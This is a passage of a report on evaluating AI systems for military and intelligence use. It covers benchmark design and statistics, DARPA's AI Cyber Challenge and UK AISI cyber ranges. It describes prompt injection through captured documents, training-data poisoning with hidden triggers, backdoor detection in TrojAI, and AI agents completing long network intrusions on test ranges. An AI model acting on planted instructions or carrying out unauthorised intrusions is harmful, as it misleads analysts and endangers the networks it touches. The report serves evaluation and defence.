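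An execution engine then runs the tasks and should record everything that defines the test article, including the model version, settings and tools. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the engine has to repeat each task to measure how often the model answers correctly. For agents, it also has to simulate the mailbox, files or network they will work in, and reset the simulation after every attempt so that a file deleted in one attempt isn't missing in the next.

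Scoring a paragraph is much harder than scoring a date, for the reasons given in the last section. The harness must also let experts review outputs and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, as the section on Lavender recommended. The results then go to a reporting layer. The agencies want reports that decision-makers can easily understand and act on. That will make it tempting to report only a single grade, but a two-page report could still give the results for each condition, the number of independent trials and the performance of whatever the unit uses now.

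The last component watches for new models, loads them and tests them automatically. This is the feature that would let testing keep up with releases, but testing many models creates a statistical trap. Suppose that 20 models take a benchmark of 400 questions, and that each would get 80% right on an endless supply of similar questions. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points

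If chance affects each model separately, the best of the 20 scores will average about 83.7%. An office that buys the top-scoring model will still get one that is right 80% of the time, like all the others. Testers can easily avoid reporting an inflated score by giving the top few models a second set of questions and reporting only their scores on that set.

### Bad connections and closed networks

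Military users often have poor connections or none, so DIU and ODNI want the harness to simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment". Testers could record or invent a schedule of delays and outages and replay it for every system, so that they all lose their connections at the same moments.

The results might change which system looks best. Suppose a large model on a distant server answers 90% of requests correctly, a small one on a local computer answers 75% correctly, and the connection to the server works 60% of the time. The large model would then answer only 54% of all requests correctly. A system that switches to the small model whenever the connection fails would get 84% right (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75%), although its users would need to know which model had answered.

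Agents can fail in worse ways. If the connection drops after an agent orders a satellite picture but before the confirmation arrives, the agent may order it again or report that it has the picture. A test that only slows the network would miss these failures, so the schedule needs interruptions in the middle of tasks.

The harness also has to run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies whose products the department selected in May for such classified environments. On a closed network, the harness can't download missing software or send answers to a commercial model for grading. Testers have to bring in everything beforehand, and the versions inside may lag behind those outside.

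Parts of this already exist. NIST runs a harness for TrojAI, a research programme on models that somebody has secretly tampered with. Participants submit their software in a container, which packages it with whatever it needs to run. NIST copies the container to a virtual machine with no network connection, where the harness calls the software once for each item in a hidden test set, until it reaches the end or the time limit. If the software returns no result for an item, the harness substitutes a default value and logs the substitution. Otherwise, a program that crashed on every hard item would be scored only on the easy ones. A frontier model is much harder to test this way, since it needs far more computing power and its maker may refuse to hand over a copy.

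### Writing a benchmark

Companies that bid for the benchmark work must describe a method that covers everything from finding out what users need to preventing vendors from gaming the results. Commercial benchmarks are unsuitable because they were written for other users. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes a strategic gap between commercial AI development and the demands of military missions in *AI Forge* (2026), its guide for university teams.

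A team of analysts might begin each morning by reading 200 reports to find out which enemy air-defence units moved overnight. The people building the benchmark would first ask the analysts how they use the list and which mistakes cause them problems. Perhaps missing a move endangers a flight, while reporting one that didn't happen wastes ten minutes of somebody's time.

Next, they would break the job into measurable tasks: find the relevant reports, extract the unit, place and time from each, recognise when two reports describe the same move, and point out contradictions. Separate scores help engineers find faults, but they can make a model look better at the whole job than it is. If a model completes each of the four tasks correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time. The benchmark therefore needs to test full mornings of work as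 well as the separate tasks.

The inputs have to represent the mission. If an author picks memorable mornings, they will be ones on which a lot happened, and a model that reports movement every day will score well. A random sample will also include quiet mornings, misspelt village names and duplicate reports. If important events are too rare in the sample, the authors can add more of them and weight the results, as with the snowy scenes in the test of the tank detector.

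Testers should write the scoring criteria before they see any output. The criteria should cover cases such as whether a position five kilometres out counts as correct, and how to score an answer of "north of the river" when the key gives the name of a village. Someone who settles such questions afterwards may favour a particular model without meaning to.

A score of 90% is hard to interpret without a comparison. The agencies want baselines from open models, according to Executive Gov. Testers can download an open model, keep a frozen copy and run it on any network for years, whereas a vendor may change or withdraw a commercial model. If the open model scores 88%, a vendor whose model scores 90% would need to justify a high price. The team of analysts also needs a human baseline.

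Validation checks whether the benchmark measures the intended skill. Testers can give the benchmark to people whose ability is already known. If trainees score as well as analysts with ten years' experience, the tasks probably don't require that experience. Testers can also split the benchmark into random halves and compare models' scores on each. If the models often rank in a different order on the two halves, the ranking is mostly noise.

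Whoever writes a test then has to maintain it, because units get new equipment and reports change format. Each new edition should keep some of the old tasks. Testers would also need to run a few old models on it to tell whether a lower score means a worse model or a harder test.

### Wrong answers in the key

Even well-known benchmarks contain many faulty items. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, which people screened before its release. A model passes a problem if its code changes satisfy a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. At least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are therefore faulty.

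The tests may not all be sound. The auditors chose problems that models failed, so they could find tests that are too strict. Tests that accept broken code would show up among the problems that models passed, so a full audit has to sample both groups.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, also had many errors. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. The benchmark had these errors even though mathematicians wrote it and many outsiders had reason to look for mistakes. A benchmark of secret reports will have fewer readers, so its errors may last longer.

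Faulty items do more than lower everyone's score. In this invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 100 of them. Model A really is better than model B, by two percentage points:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 900 sound questions | 740 | 735 |
| Correct answers to the 100 faulty questions | 80 | 65 |
| True score | 820 | 800 |
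| Recorded score if A matches 5 wrong keys and B matches 10 | 745 | 745 |
| Recorded score if A matches 5 wrong keys and B matches 30 | 745 | 765 |

On a faulty question, the harness marks the correct answer wrong and gives credit only for the key's wrong answer. B gives 35 wrong answers to the faulty questions. The models tie if 10 of those answers match the key, but if 30 match, B appears to lead by two points and an office that trusts the ranking buys the worse model.

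If the errors in the key were random, A would usually stay ahead, but by slightly less. The ranking reverses only if B makes the same mistakes as the key. This can happen if an earlier version of B helped to draft the answers, if B and the people who wrote the key relied on the same misleading report, or if B's developers trained it on the leaked key. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 900 on this benchmark, so a score of 930 would be evidence that something had gone wrong.

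Checking the answer key is slow but feasible. If two experts each spend 15 minutes on every question, 1,000 questions take 500 hours of expert time. Testers could save time by starting with questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key. They would still need to check a random sample of the rest, because otherwise the models' answers alone would determine which parts of the key get checked.

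### Leaked questions and NIST's hidden data

OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. A small leak can change a ranking. Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly and 98% of those it was trained on. If its training data included a fifth of the benchmark, it scores 75.6% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 98%) and beats a model that scores 74% without having trained on any of the questions.

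Secret test questions are unlikely to appear on a public website, but they can leak in other ways. When a vendor runs the model on its own servers, every question passes through them. Contractors who tune a model for an agency may also see past test questions. Even a developer who sees only the scores can submit 50 slightly different versions and keep the highest-scoring one, which adapts the model to that set of questions.

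NIST opened a public testbed in July 2026 that addresses part of the problem. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which NIST compares models on data their developers have not seen. It will expand in four phases. The first has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST is accepting very few additional models and tests while it works out the procedure. None of the three is an intelligence task, so the testbed is more useful to Mystic Depot as an example of how to keep data hidden than as a source of scores.

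Testers can also look for leaks directly. They write two sets of questions of equal difficulty, release one for practice and keep the other hidden. If a model scores 90% on the released set and 75% on the hidden one, testers should trust the hidden score. The hidden set also becomes less reliable with use, so an agency should limit how often each vendor may take the test and retire questions after a while.

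### Whether a difference in scores means anything

The agencies want benchmarks that distinguish different levels of performance. Suppose two models take 1,000 questions, all with correct keys, and A scores two points more than B. Both get most of the questions right and both fail some others, and none of those questions help to tell the models apart. The evidence comes from the questions on which only one succeeds. If A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 40, then:

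z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

A value above 1.96 is the usual standard for ruling out chance at the 95% level, so the benchmark can only just detect the difference. With 250 questions and the same proportions, the counts would be 15 and 10 and z would be 1, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adding questions helps, and so does choosing them better, because a question that nearly every model answers correctly takes up testing time and adds almost nothing to a comparison.

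A benchmark can be accurate, secret and good at distinguishing between models, yet still fail to predict which one will help analysts. To check this, an agency has to compare benchmark scores with results in the field, and it may have few models to compare. With five models, a correlation of 0.8 between scores and field results has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 20 models, the interval for the same correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.92. No agency will put 20 models into service just to validate a test, but several agencies could pool their results if they used the same harness, which may be the best argument for a common one.

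Users are one reason the prediction can fail. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes the Air Combat Evolution programme, in which test pilots could override software that flew air-combat manoeuvres and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The memo recommends benchmarks for particular regions and continued testing after deployment, but says nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests.

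### Attacking a model on purpose

An enemy who knows that analysts use a language model will try to mislead it, and nothing described so far accounts for that. DIU and ODNI therefore also want automated red-teaming, in which software attacks the model as an adversary would.

One kind of attack hides instructions in text that the model will retrieve. A language model receives its user's request and the documents to be summarised as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from content. Someone who expects a document to be captured could include a sentence telling the model to leave a certain unit out of its summary. To test for this, red-teamers add a harmless instruction to some of the documents, such as a request to end the summary with a particular word. They also give the model the same documents without the instruction, and the difference between the two sets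 of answers shows how often the instruction worked.

Defences need testing as well. The obvious defence, a filter that removes anything resembling an instruction, could also remove intercepted orders, which are common in intelligence reports and are what many analysts are looking for. A filter that stops every attack but deletes a tenth of the enemy's real orders may do more harm than the attacks. Testers should therefore report how much genuine material the filter removes.

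Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a mark painted on a vehicle. Ordinary accuracy tests are almost useless for detecting this, because the test set won't include the trigger unless the testers already know about it. In the TrojAI evaluations, the hidden test set consists of trained models, and the submitted software has to judge whether each one contains a trigger. An attacker can also poison the documents that a model searches, which requires no access to its training.

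Software can repeat thousands of known attacks on every new version of a model, so it is good at detecting when an update has reopened an old weakness. People are slower but can invent attacks, follow up on a strange answer and use what they know about the mission. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests having the Pentagon's own specialists do this work before deployment, because they know about classified threats that a vendor is unlikely to reproduce. Testers can then add each attack that a person discovers to the automated set.

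In January 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also announced the results of a crowdsourced pilot in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models as tools for summarising medical notes and as advice chatbots, and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. These findings are useful for fixing the models, but they don't show how often the models fail. 800 findings would be one for every ten conversations if the participants held 8,000, but one for every hundred if they held 80,000. Several participants may also have reported the same weakness, and all of them were looking for problems, which most users don't do.

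Even when reported with the number of attempts, a success rate applies only to the attacks the testers chose. Suppose 50 of 1,000 automated attacks work on an old version of a model and 10 of the same 1,000 work on the new one. The new version resists those attacks better, but that 1% can't be taken as its failure rate in war, because the enemy will drop the attacks that fail and repeat the ones that work.

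A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the first section's formula for runs without a failure gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts. If a single success could expose a source or remove a warning from an assessment, the agency needs to limit how many attempts an outsider can make and what the model can do when one succeeds.

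## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and the use of planted flaws

Nobody has a full list of the flaws in a large, real program, so testers can check whether the flaws a tool reports are real, but they can't tell what share of the total it found. To get around this in its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA planted its own flaws in real open-source programs and counted how many the competing systems found.

The contest ran from 2023 to 2025, and seven of 42 teams reached the final. Each finalist had built a system that combined language models with conventional bug-finding tools and had to run for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers gave each team $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use. The programs they searched included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. In some tasks the systems had to search a whole program,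 and in others they received a recent change to the code and looked for flaws that it had introduced or exposed. The flaw might lie outside the changed lines. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a repair system built for the contest, gives the example of a change that switches on a feature that already contained a flaw.

### Proving a find and checking a repair

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required teams to support each find with an input that crashed the program, and the organisers had to be able to reproduce the crash. The input had to enter through a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds data to one part of the software. This is unrelated to the evaluation harness in the last section. No grader has to judge whether such a find is genuine, because a false alarm doesn't crash the program.

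To check a repair, the organisers applied it to the source code, rebuilt the program and tested its normal functions. They then ran the repaired program on every crashing input for that flaw from all seven teams and the people who had planted it. Suppose a program crashes on any name longer than 64 characters, and a team has shown this with a 70-character name. A repair that rejects only 70-character names would stop that team's input, but a rival's 90-character name would still crash the program. *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by the eventual runner-up, Trail of Bits, explains that this rule was meant to reward repairs that address the cause of a flaw. The rules also forbade editing the tests or removing a flaw by severely impairing the program.

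Teams earned 2 points for proving a flaw, 6 for repairing one, and 1 for correctly judging whether an alert about a possible flaw was genuine. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. In a 12-hour task, a team that proved a flaw at hour three and repaired it at hour six would earn 1.75 points for the proof and 4.5 for the repair. Correctly linking the two submissions added half their combined score, or 3.125 points, and a wrong link subtracted the same amount.

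The organisers then multiplied the score for each task by an accuracy factor, in which r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)^4

This penalty is light, since a team with half its submissions wrong loses only about 6% of its points. Theori, which had an overall accuracy of 44%, lost 16.3 points, about 7% of its total, but without the penalty it would have finished second instead of third. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis written partly by contestants and organisers, counts 63 repairs from Theori, of which 32% were accurate. The volunteers who maintain an open-source program would probably object to reviewing three repairs to get one good one. DARPA's weights suited a research contest meant to encourage experiments, but a unit choosing a tool would need to set its own.

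### The results, and a corrected answer key

In August 2025 DARPA announced that the teams had found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the 70 to 63, though the old figure still appears in a DARPA podcast. The correction raised recall from 77% to 86%, although the systems' results had not changed. The organisers miscounted flaws they had planted themselves, so even this kind of ground truth needs an audit.

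The corrected page also says that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but the 43 flaws they patched were 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA (2024) reported that teams at the 2024 semifinal found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15, or 37% and 25% of those planted, but the flaws and computing budgets were different.

The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, proved 43 flaws, including some that nobody had planted, so its recall was at most 68%. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, found 28 flaws and repaired 19, according to its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. At least one of the 28 was unplanted, so its recall was at most 43%. An agency that installs one of these systems should expect recall similar to these individual figures rather than the combined 86%.

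DARPA put the cost at about $152 a task. Slides by its programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, define this as total spending of $359,000 divided by the number of successful submissions of any kind. That implies about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws, so the figure must include many duplicates. One team generated over 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. Dividing the same spending by the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count, planted and unplanted, gives about $5,000 each. That may still be cheap compared with expert labour, but it is 33 times the advertised figure and excludes the cost of building the systems.

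The ranking measured endurance as much as skill. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which method finds flaws best, but they are useful to a buyer, who needs software that keeps running throughout an operation.

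### Estimating how many real flaws remain

Planting flaws takes a lot of work at first. People wrote most of the challenge's flaws by hand, modelling them on past flaws without copying any that a language model might have seen in training. Testing then takes little work, because the organisers have an input that triggers each flaw, and software can score any number of systems without an expert reading their reports. Testers can also measure recall, the share of planted flaws that a system finds, and use it to estimate how many real flaws nobody has found.

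The method is called error seeding. Let S be the number of planted flaws, s the number of those that the systems found, and f the number of real flaws they found. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the systems found the same share of both, and:

estimated real flaws = f × S / s

DARPA reported that 18 unplanted flaws had been found. With the original count of 70 planted flaws, of which 54 were found, the estimated total of unplanted flaws is 18 × 70 / 54, or about 23. The corrected count of 63 gives 18 × 63 / 54 = 21, which leaves only three undiscovered. Sampling error alone widens this estimate to between 19 and 24, because the 95% confidence interval for a recall of 54 out of 63 runs from about 75% to 93%. That range is still too narrow because the planted flaws were not independent. Five of them were the same mistake repeated in one large function.

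The number of real finds has changed as well. Zhang and colleagues recounted the unplanted flaws and arrived at 25, of which the teams repaired 12, compared with 11 repairs in DARPA's count. The table shows how both totals depend on the recall for real flaws:

| Assumption about real flaws | Recall | Estimate from 18 finds | Estimate from 25 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As easy as planted ones | 86% | 21 | 29 |
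| As easy as the planted ones that a basic tool misses | 76% | 24 | 33 |
| Half as easy as planted ones | 43% | 42 | 58 |

If real flaws are half as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated total only doubles, but the number still undiscovered rises from three to 24. Someone deciding whether a program is safe to use cares about the number undiscovered, which depends heavily on an assumption the contest did not test.

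### Whether planted flaws are as easy to find as real ones

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who ran a plain fuzzer on the contest's programs. A fuzzer feeds a program many variations of an input until something crashes, and it needs no language model. With up to six hours per run, the fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers had made some of the flaws easy on purpose, including most of those in Wireshark, to test repairs and the sorting of duplicates.

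The contest drew its programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. Many of the real flaws that a fuzzer could find quickly were probably gone before the contest began, while the planted ones were new. The middle row of the table allows for this by using only the 29 planted flaws that the plain fuzzer missed, of which the contest systems found 22.

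Real flaws may be even harder to find. Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in tasks that gave the system a code change, usually of a few hundred lines, that pointed towards the flaw. A system looking for an old flaw in a program of 740,000 lines would have no such hint.

The real flaws that were found also differed in type from the planted ones. Of the 15 unplanted Java flaws in the recount, 14 made the program run out of memory or overflow its stack, which usually lets an attacker stop a program but not take it over. Many planted flaws were of more dangerous types, such as those that let an attacker run commands. Recall measured on one mix of flaws may not apply to another, and the real flaws that nobody found may be a different mix from both the planted flaws and the real ones that were found.

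All this suggests that 21 is too low, but not by how much. Testers could learn more by waiting for maintainers and outside researchers to find more flaws in the versions that the contest used. DARPA says that maintainers independently found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time. Suppose that over the next two years outsiders find 20 flaws that were reachable in the contest, and the systems had found 8 of them. Recall on real flaws would then be about 40%, less than half of the figure for planted ones. Even that estimate could be too high, because flaws that outsiders find may be easier than average.

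### Repairs that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simple repair agents, both running a model from early 2025, a crashing input for each planted flaw. They checked the repairs automatically, and two people then reviewed those that passed every check. Of the repairs that passed, 20 of 53 (38%) from one agent and 26 of 57 (46%) from the other were wrong.

Some of these repairs stopped the symptom but left its cause in place. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would often set a maximum number of repetitions. Other repairs changed what the program did. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and no functional test covered those pixels. Another repair made part of a program's encoding logic unreachable, and a third stopped a crash by never releasing a piece of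 memory, so the program would use more and more memory over time.

The contest's own systems made such mistakes too, though mostly at lower rates. One team, Shellphish, ran a fuzzer on each repaired program for five minutes as part of its method, and it had no inaccurate repairs. But it had only 11 repairs that counted, and 11 repairs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 24%.

Fuzzing a repaired program catches incomplete repairs, but it would not detect a wrong colour in the output. To find errors like that, testers could run the old and new versions on thousands of ordinary inputs and have a person look at every difference in output. This would not check behaviour that the inputs don't exercise, so a repair to important software still needs a reviewer who understands the code. In the experiment, the two agents cost $341 to run, and reviewing their repairs took two person-weeks.

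### Newer models and real code

Models have improved a great deal since the final, but there is little public evidence on comparable tasks. In June 2026 the security company RunSybil claimed, in the title of a post listed in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), to have reproduced the contest's top results with generally available models and $600. The claim is plausible because basic tools could find many of the flaws. But reproducing the results is not equivalent to winning the contest, because DARPA had promised to publish the systems and the tasks, so later models may have trained on them.

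OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which began in June 2026, applies frontier models to 19 open-source projects, including Linux and Python. *Drishti* (2026), a paper on auditing mobile-network software, reports that Patch the Planet has identified hundreds of security issues and had dozens of fixes accepted, with engineers reviewing every finding before maintainers see it. These results matter more to users than a contest score because the flaws are real and the software is important, but nobody knows how many flaws the models missed.

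Better models have not solved the problem of checking repairs either. According to work on the Kumushi repair system, also described in *Drishti*, automatic pass-or-fail checks no longer separate the best systems. If every leading system passes, the remaining differences between them are in errors that only a reviewer would catch.

### Classified, old and embedded software

The contest covered programs written in C or Java, with source code available, running on ordinary server and PC processors. A flaw counted only if it caused a crash through an existing harness. Much military software fails at least one of these conditions.

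The training data of language models probably includes curl's source code and years of discussion about it, but it does not include the code of a classified radar. The models could therefore find a much smaller share of the flaws in the radar's code. The contest systems also relied on commercial models, so testers on an isolated network would have to repeat the test with whatever model is approved there.

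Old systems may use languages that few programmers still know, and their source code is sometimes missing. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, used programs without source code, but these were specially written for a simplified operating system. Even minor oddities caused trouble in the newer contest, and a logistics program from the 1980s is likely to have bigger ones. Some competing systems failed to start on programs with an unusual build process. Wireshark took so long to build that the winning system ran out of time to repair a flaw that one of its components could fix in the laboratory.

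The results covered almost no embedded software, which runs inside equipment such as a missile or a radio. The organisers included FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, networking software for such devices, but supplied no harness for either, so neither was scored. Embedded software often has to respond within a fixed time. A repair that adds a slow check could pass every functional test on a desktop computer but still make a flight controller miss its deadline, so testers would need to repeat the tests on the real hardware.

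Tests that rely on crashes would miss some flaws in all three kinds of software. For example, a program may run without crashing while it shows secret files to a user who lacks the right clearance. Testers could plant such flaws, but they would need a separate check for each rule the program is supposed to enforce.

Planting flaws may work better on classified code than on public code. In the contest, a system could have exposed many of the planted flaws by comparing each program with its public version, so DARPA had to forbid this. Classified code has no public version to compare. An agency could plant flaws in an isolated copy of its own software, modelled on flaws its engineers have fixed in the past, and measure a system's recall on the code it needs to protect. It would have to ensure that the altered copy never entered service.

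## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The systems in DARPA's contest found flaws in programs, but someone attacking a network also has to get from one computer to the next, often in dozens of steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are imitation networks for staging attacks and defences. An armed force would need to know how often an agent completes an operation and how often it acts against a system that nobody authorised it to touch, and AISI's 2026 results are relevant to both.

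### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four segments, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The agent starts with access to the network and has to copy data from a protected database. The designers planted weaknesses that form a 32-step chain, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

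Each run is scored on whether the agent finished and how many steps it completed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that group the 32 steps, which testers also use to track progress. Partial scores were essential while no model could finish, because otherwise every model would have scored zero.

A run ends when the agent has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A run this long cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that this later Claude model was still making progress when it reached the limit, so some runs counted as failures might have succeeded with more tokens.

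Models given the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts to run. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. For the price of one Opus run, a tester could buy 71 with DeepSeek. If each run had an independent 5% chance of finishing, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 71 finished. The extra runs would be wasted if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

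Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a later version of Mythos Preview:

| Model | Runs finished | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
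| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These exact intervals come directly from the binomial distribution. For 3 of 10, the lower limit is 6.7%, the completion rate at which an agent would finish three or more runs only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 65.2%, the rate at which it would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

### What ten runs can and cannot separate

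The later version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many runs as the first, but the two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are the same, so a direct comparison is better. The two versions finished 9 of their 20 runs between them. If they were equally good, chance alone would decide which version got those nine successes, and the number of ways to split them gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 6 and 3:

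2 × (27,720 + 5,940 + 495 + 11) / 184,756 = 0.37

Two equally good agents would therefore differ by this much in more than a third of such comparisons. Even the gap between Opus 4.6, which never finished, and the first version of Mythos Preview could be due to chance, since the same calculation gives p = 0.21. In the table, only the difference between 0 and 6 finished runs is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.01).

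If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $85 a run, those 84 runs would cost roughly $7,100, a small sum for a government deciding which model to put on its networks. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that it says keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. Such a tool has to correct for checking the results repeatedly.

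Ten runs are enough to show that a model can carry out the whole attack on this network, provided it completes at least one. That may be all a government needs to know if it is worried about what criminals might do. But a commander who plans to use the agent once, on a particular night, needs to know how often it succeeds.

Counting steps uses more of the information in each run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But an agent that always stops at step 22 has the same average as one that finishes half its runs and stops at step 12 in the others. Mythos Preview was closer to the second, since its three complete runs account for 96 of about 220 steps and the other seven averaged about 18.

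An agent that gets stuck at step 11 of a 32-step range never attempts steps 12 to 32, so ten runs don't amount to 320 trials. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result gave little evidence about its skill with that equipment. The later version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI adds that a stalled run doesn't show whether the agent lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. Testers could find out by starting some runs at step 12. If the agent then completes the next ten steps, it has the skill for them but couldn't reach them when it started from the beginning.

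Like AISI's tests, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that covers several simulated networks, found large differences between repeated runs of the same system.

### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, called Zero Energy. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its network has many of the protections a careful organisation would install. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, without planting a route through it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, helped review the design.

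OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

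Twelve runs are enough to show a difference here because the difference is so large. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, all three failures would fall to it by chance just once in 455 times. The success rate is less certain, since 12 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 22%. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are weak evidence about results on other networks.

A range without a planted route avoids the problem, raised in the last section, that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. But it is harder to score, because there is no list of steps to count, and until some agent succeeds, testers can't tell whether the agents are weak or the task is impossible. Testers may also fail to notice a route they created by accident. A configuration error in Zero Energy gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still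 had no login credentials. AISI plans to correct this and to test agents starting both outside and inside the network. Until then, the result is evidence about an attacker who already has some access.

The range is also limited because it is small, has no real users or cloud services, and ran without software updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released version has stricter safeguards. Mythos Preview raises the same question of which version a result applies to, because its two versions have the same name.

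Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI will therefore have to build ranges faster or vary the ones it has.

### What a range without live defenders can show

The Last Ones has no defenders, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy runs automated protection on its computers, but nobody investigates alerts or cuts off an intruder. These ranges can show that an agent is able to plan and carry out a long attack, and that one generation of models does it better than the last, but not that the agent would evade active defenders. The NCSC's Peter Haigh is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) as saying that the Zero Energy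 results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The lack of defenders also changes what a completion rate means. An agent that finishes 30% of its runs will finish at least one run in five 83% of the time, if the runs are independent and each begins on a fresh network. On a defended network, a failed attempt may put the defenders on guard. Suppose they notice half of the failures and then shut the attacker out for good. With p for the chance of success in each attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is:

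p / (1 − (1 − p)/2) = 0.3 / 0.65 = 46%

Further attempts would not raise it, no matter how many were made. For an armed force, a failed attempt also does harm that the range does not measure, such as revealing to the enemy which networks the force is interested in.

Testers can learn something about detection without hiring defenders by recording every alert that the network's security software raises and comparing the time of the first one with the time a security team would need to respond. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that reliably cut off the intruder within five hours would have stopped all 12. This doesn't show whether a team would have noticed the intruder in time. *AgentCyberRange* found that agents left warning signals when the network defended itself, which suggests that a good team would often have had something to notice.

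Replaying recorded alerts still doesn't show how the attacking agent and the defenders would react. An agent that meets resistance may slow down, and defenders who see twenty false alarms a day may ignore a real one. Measuring these reactions requires people or defensive software working on the network during the attack.

### Time horizons, and how to score cheating

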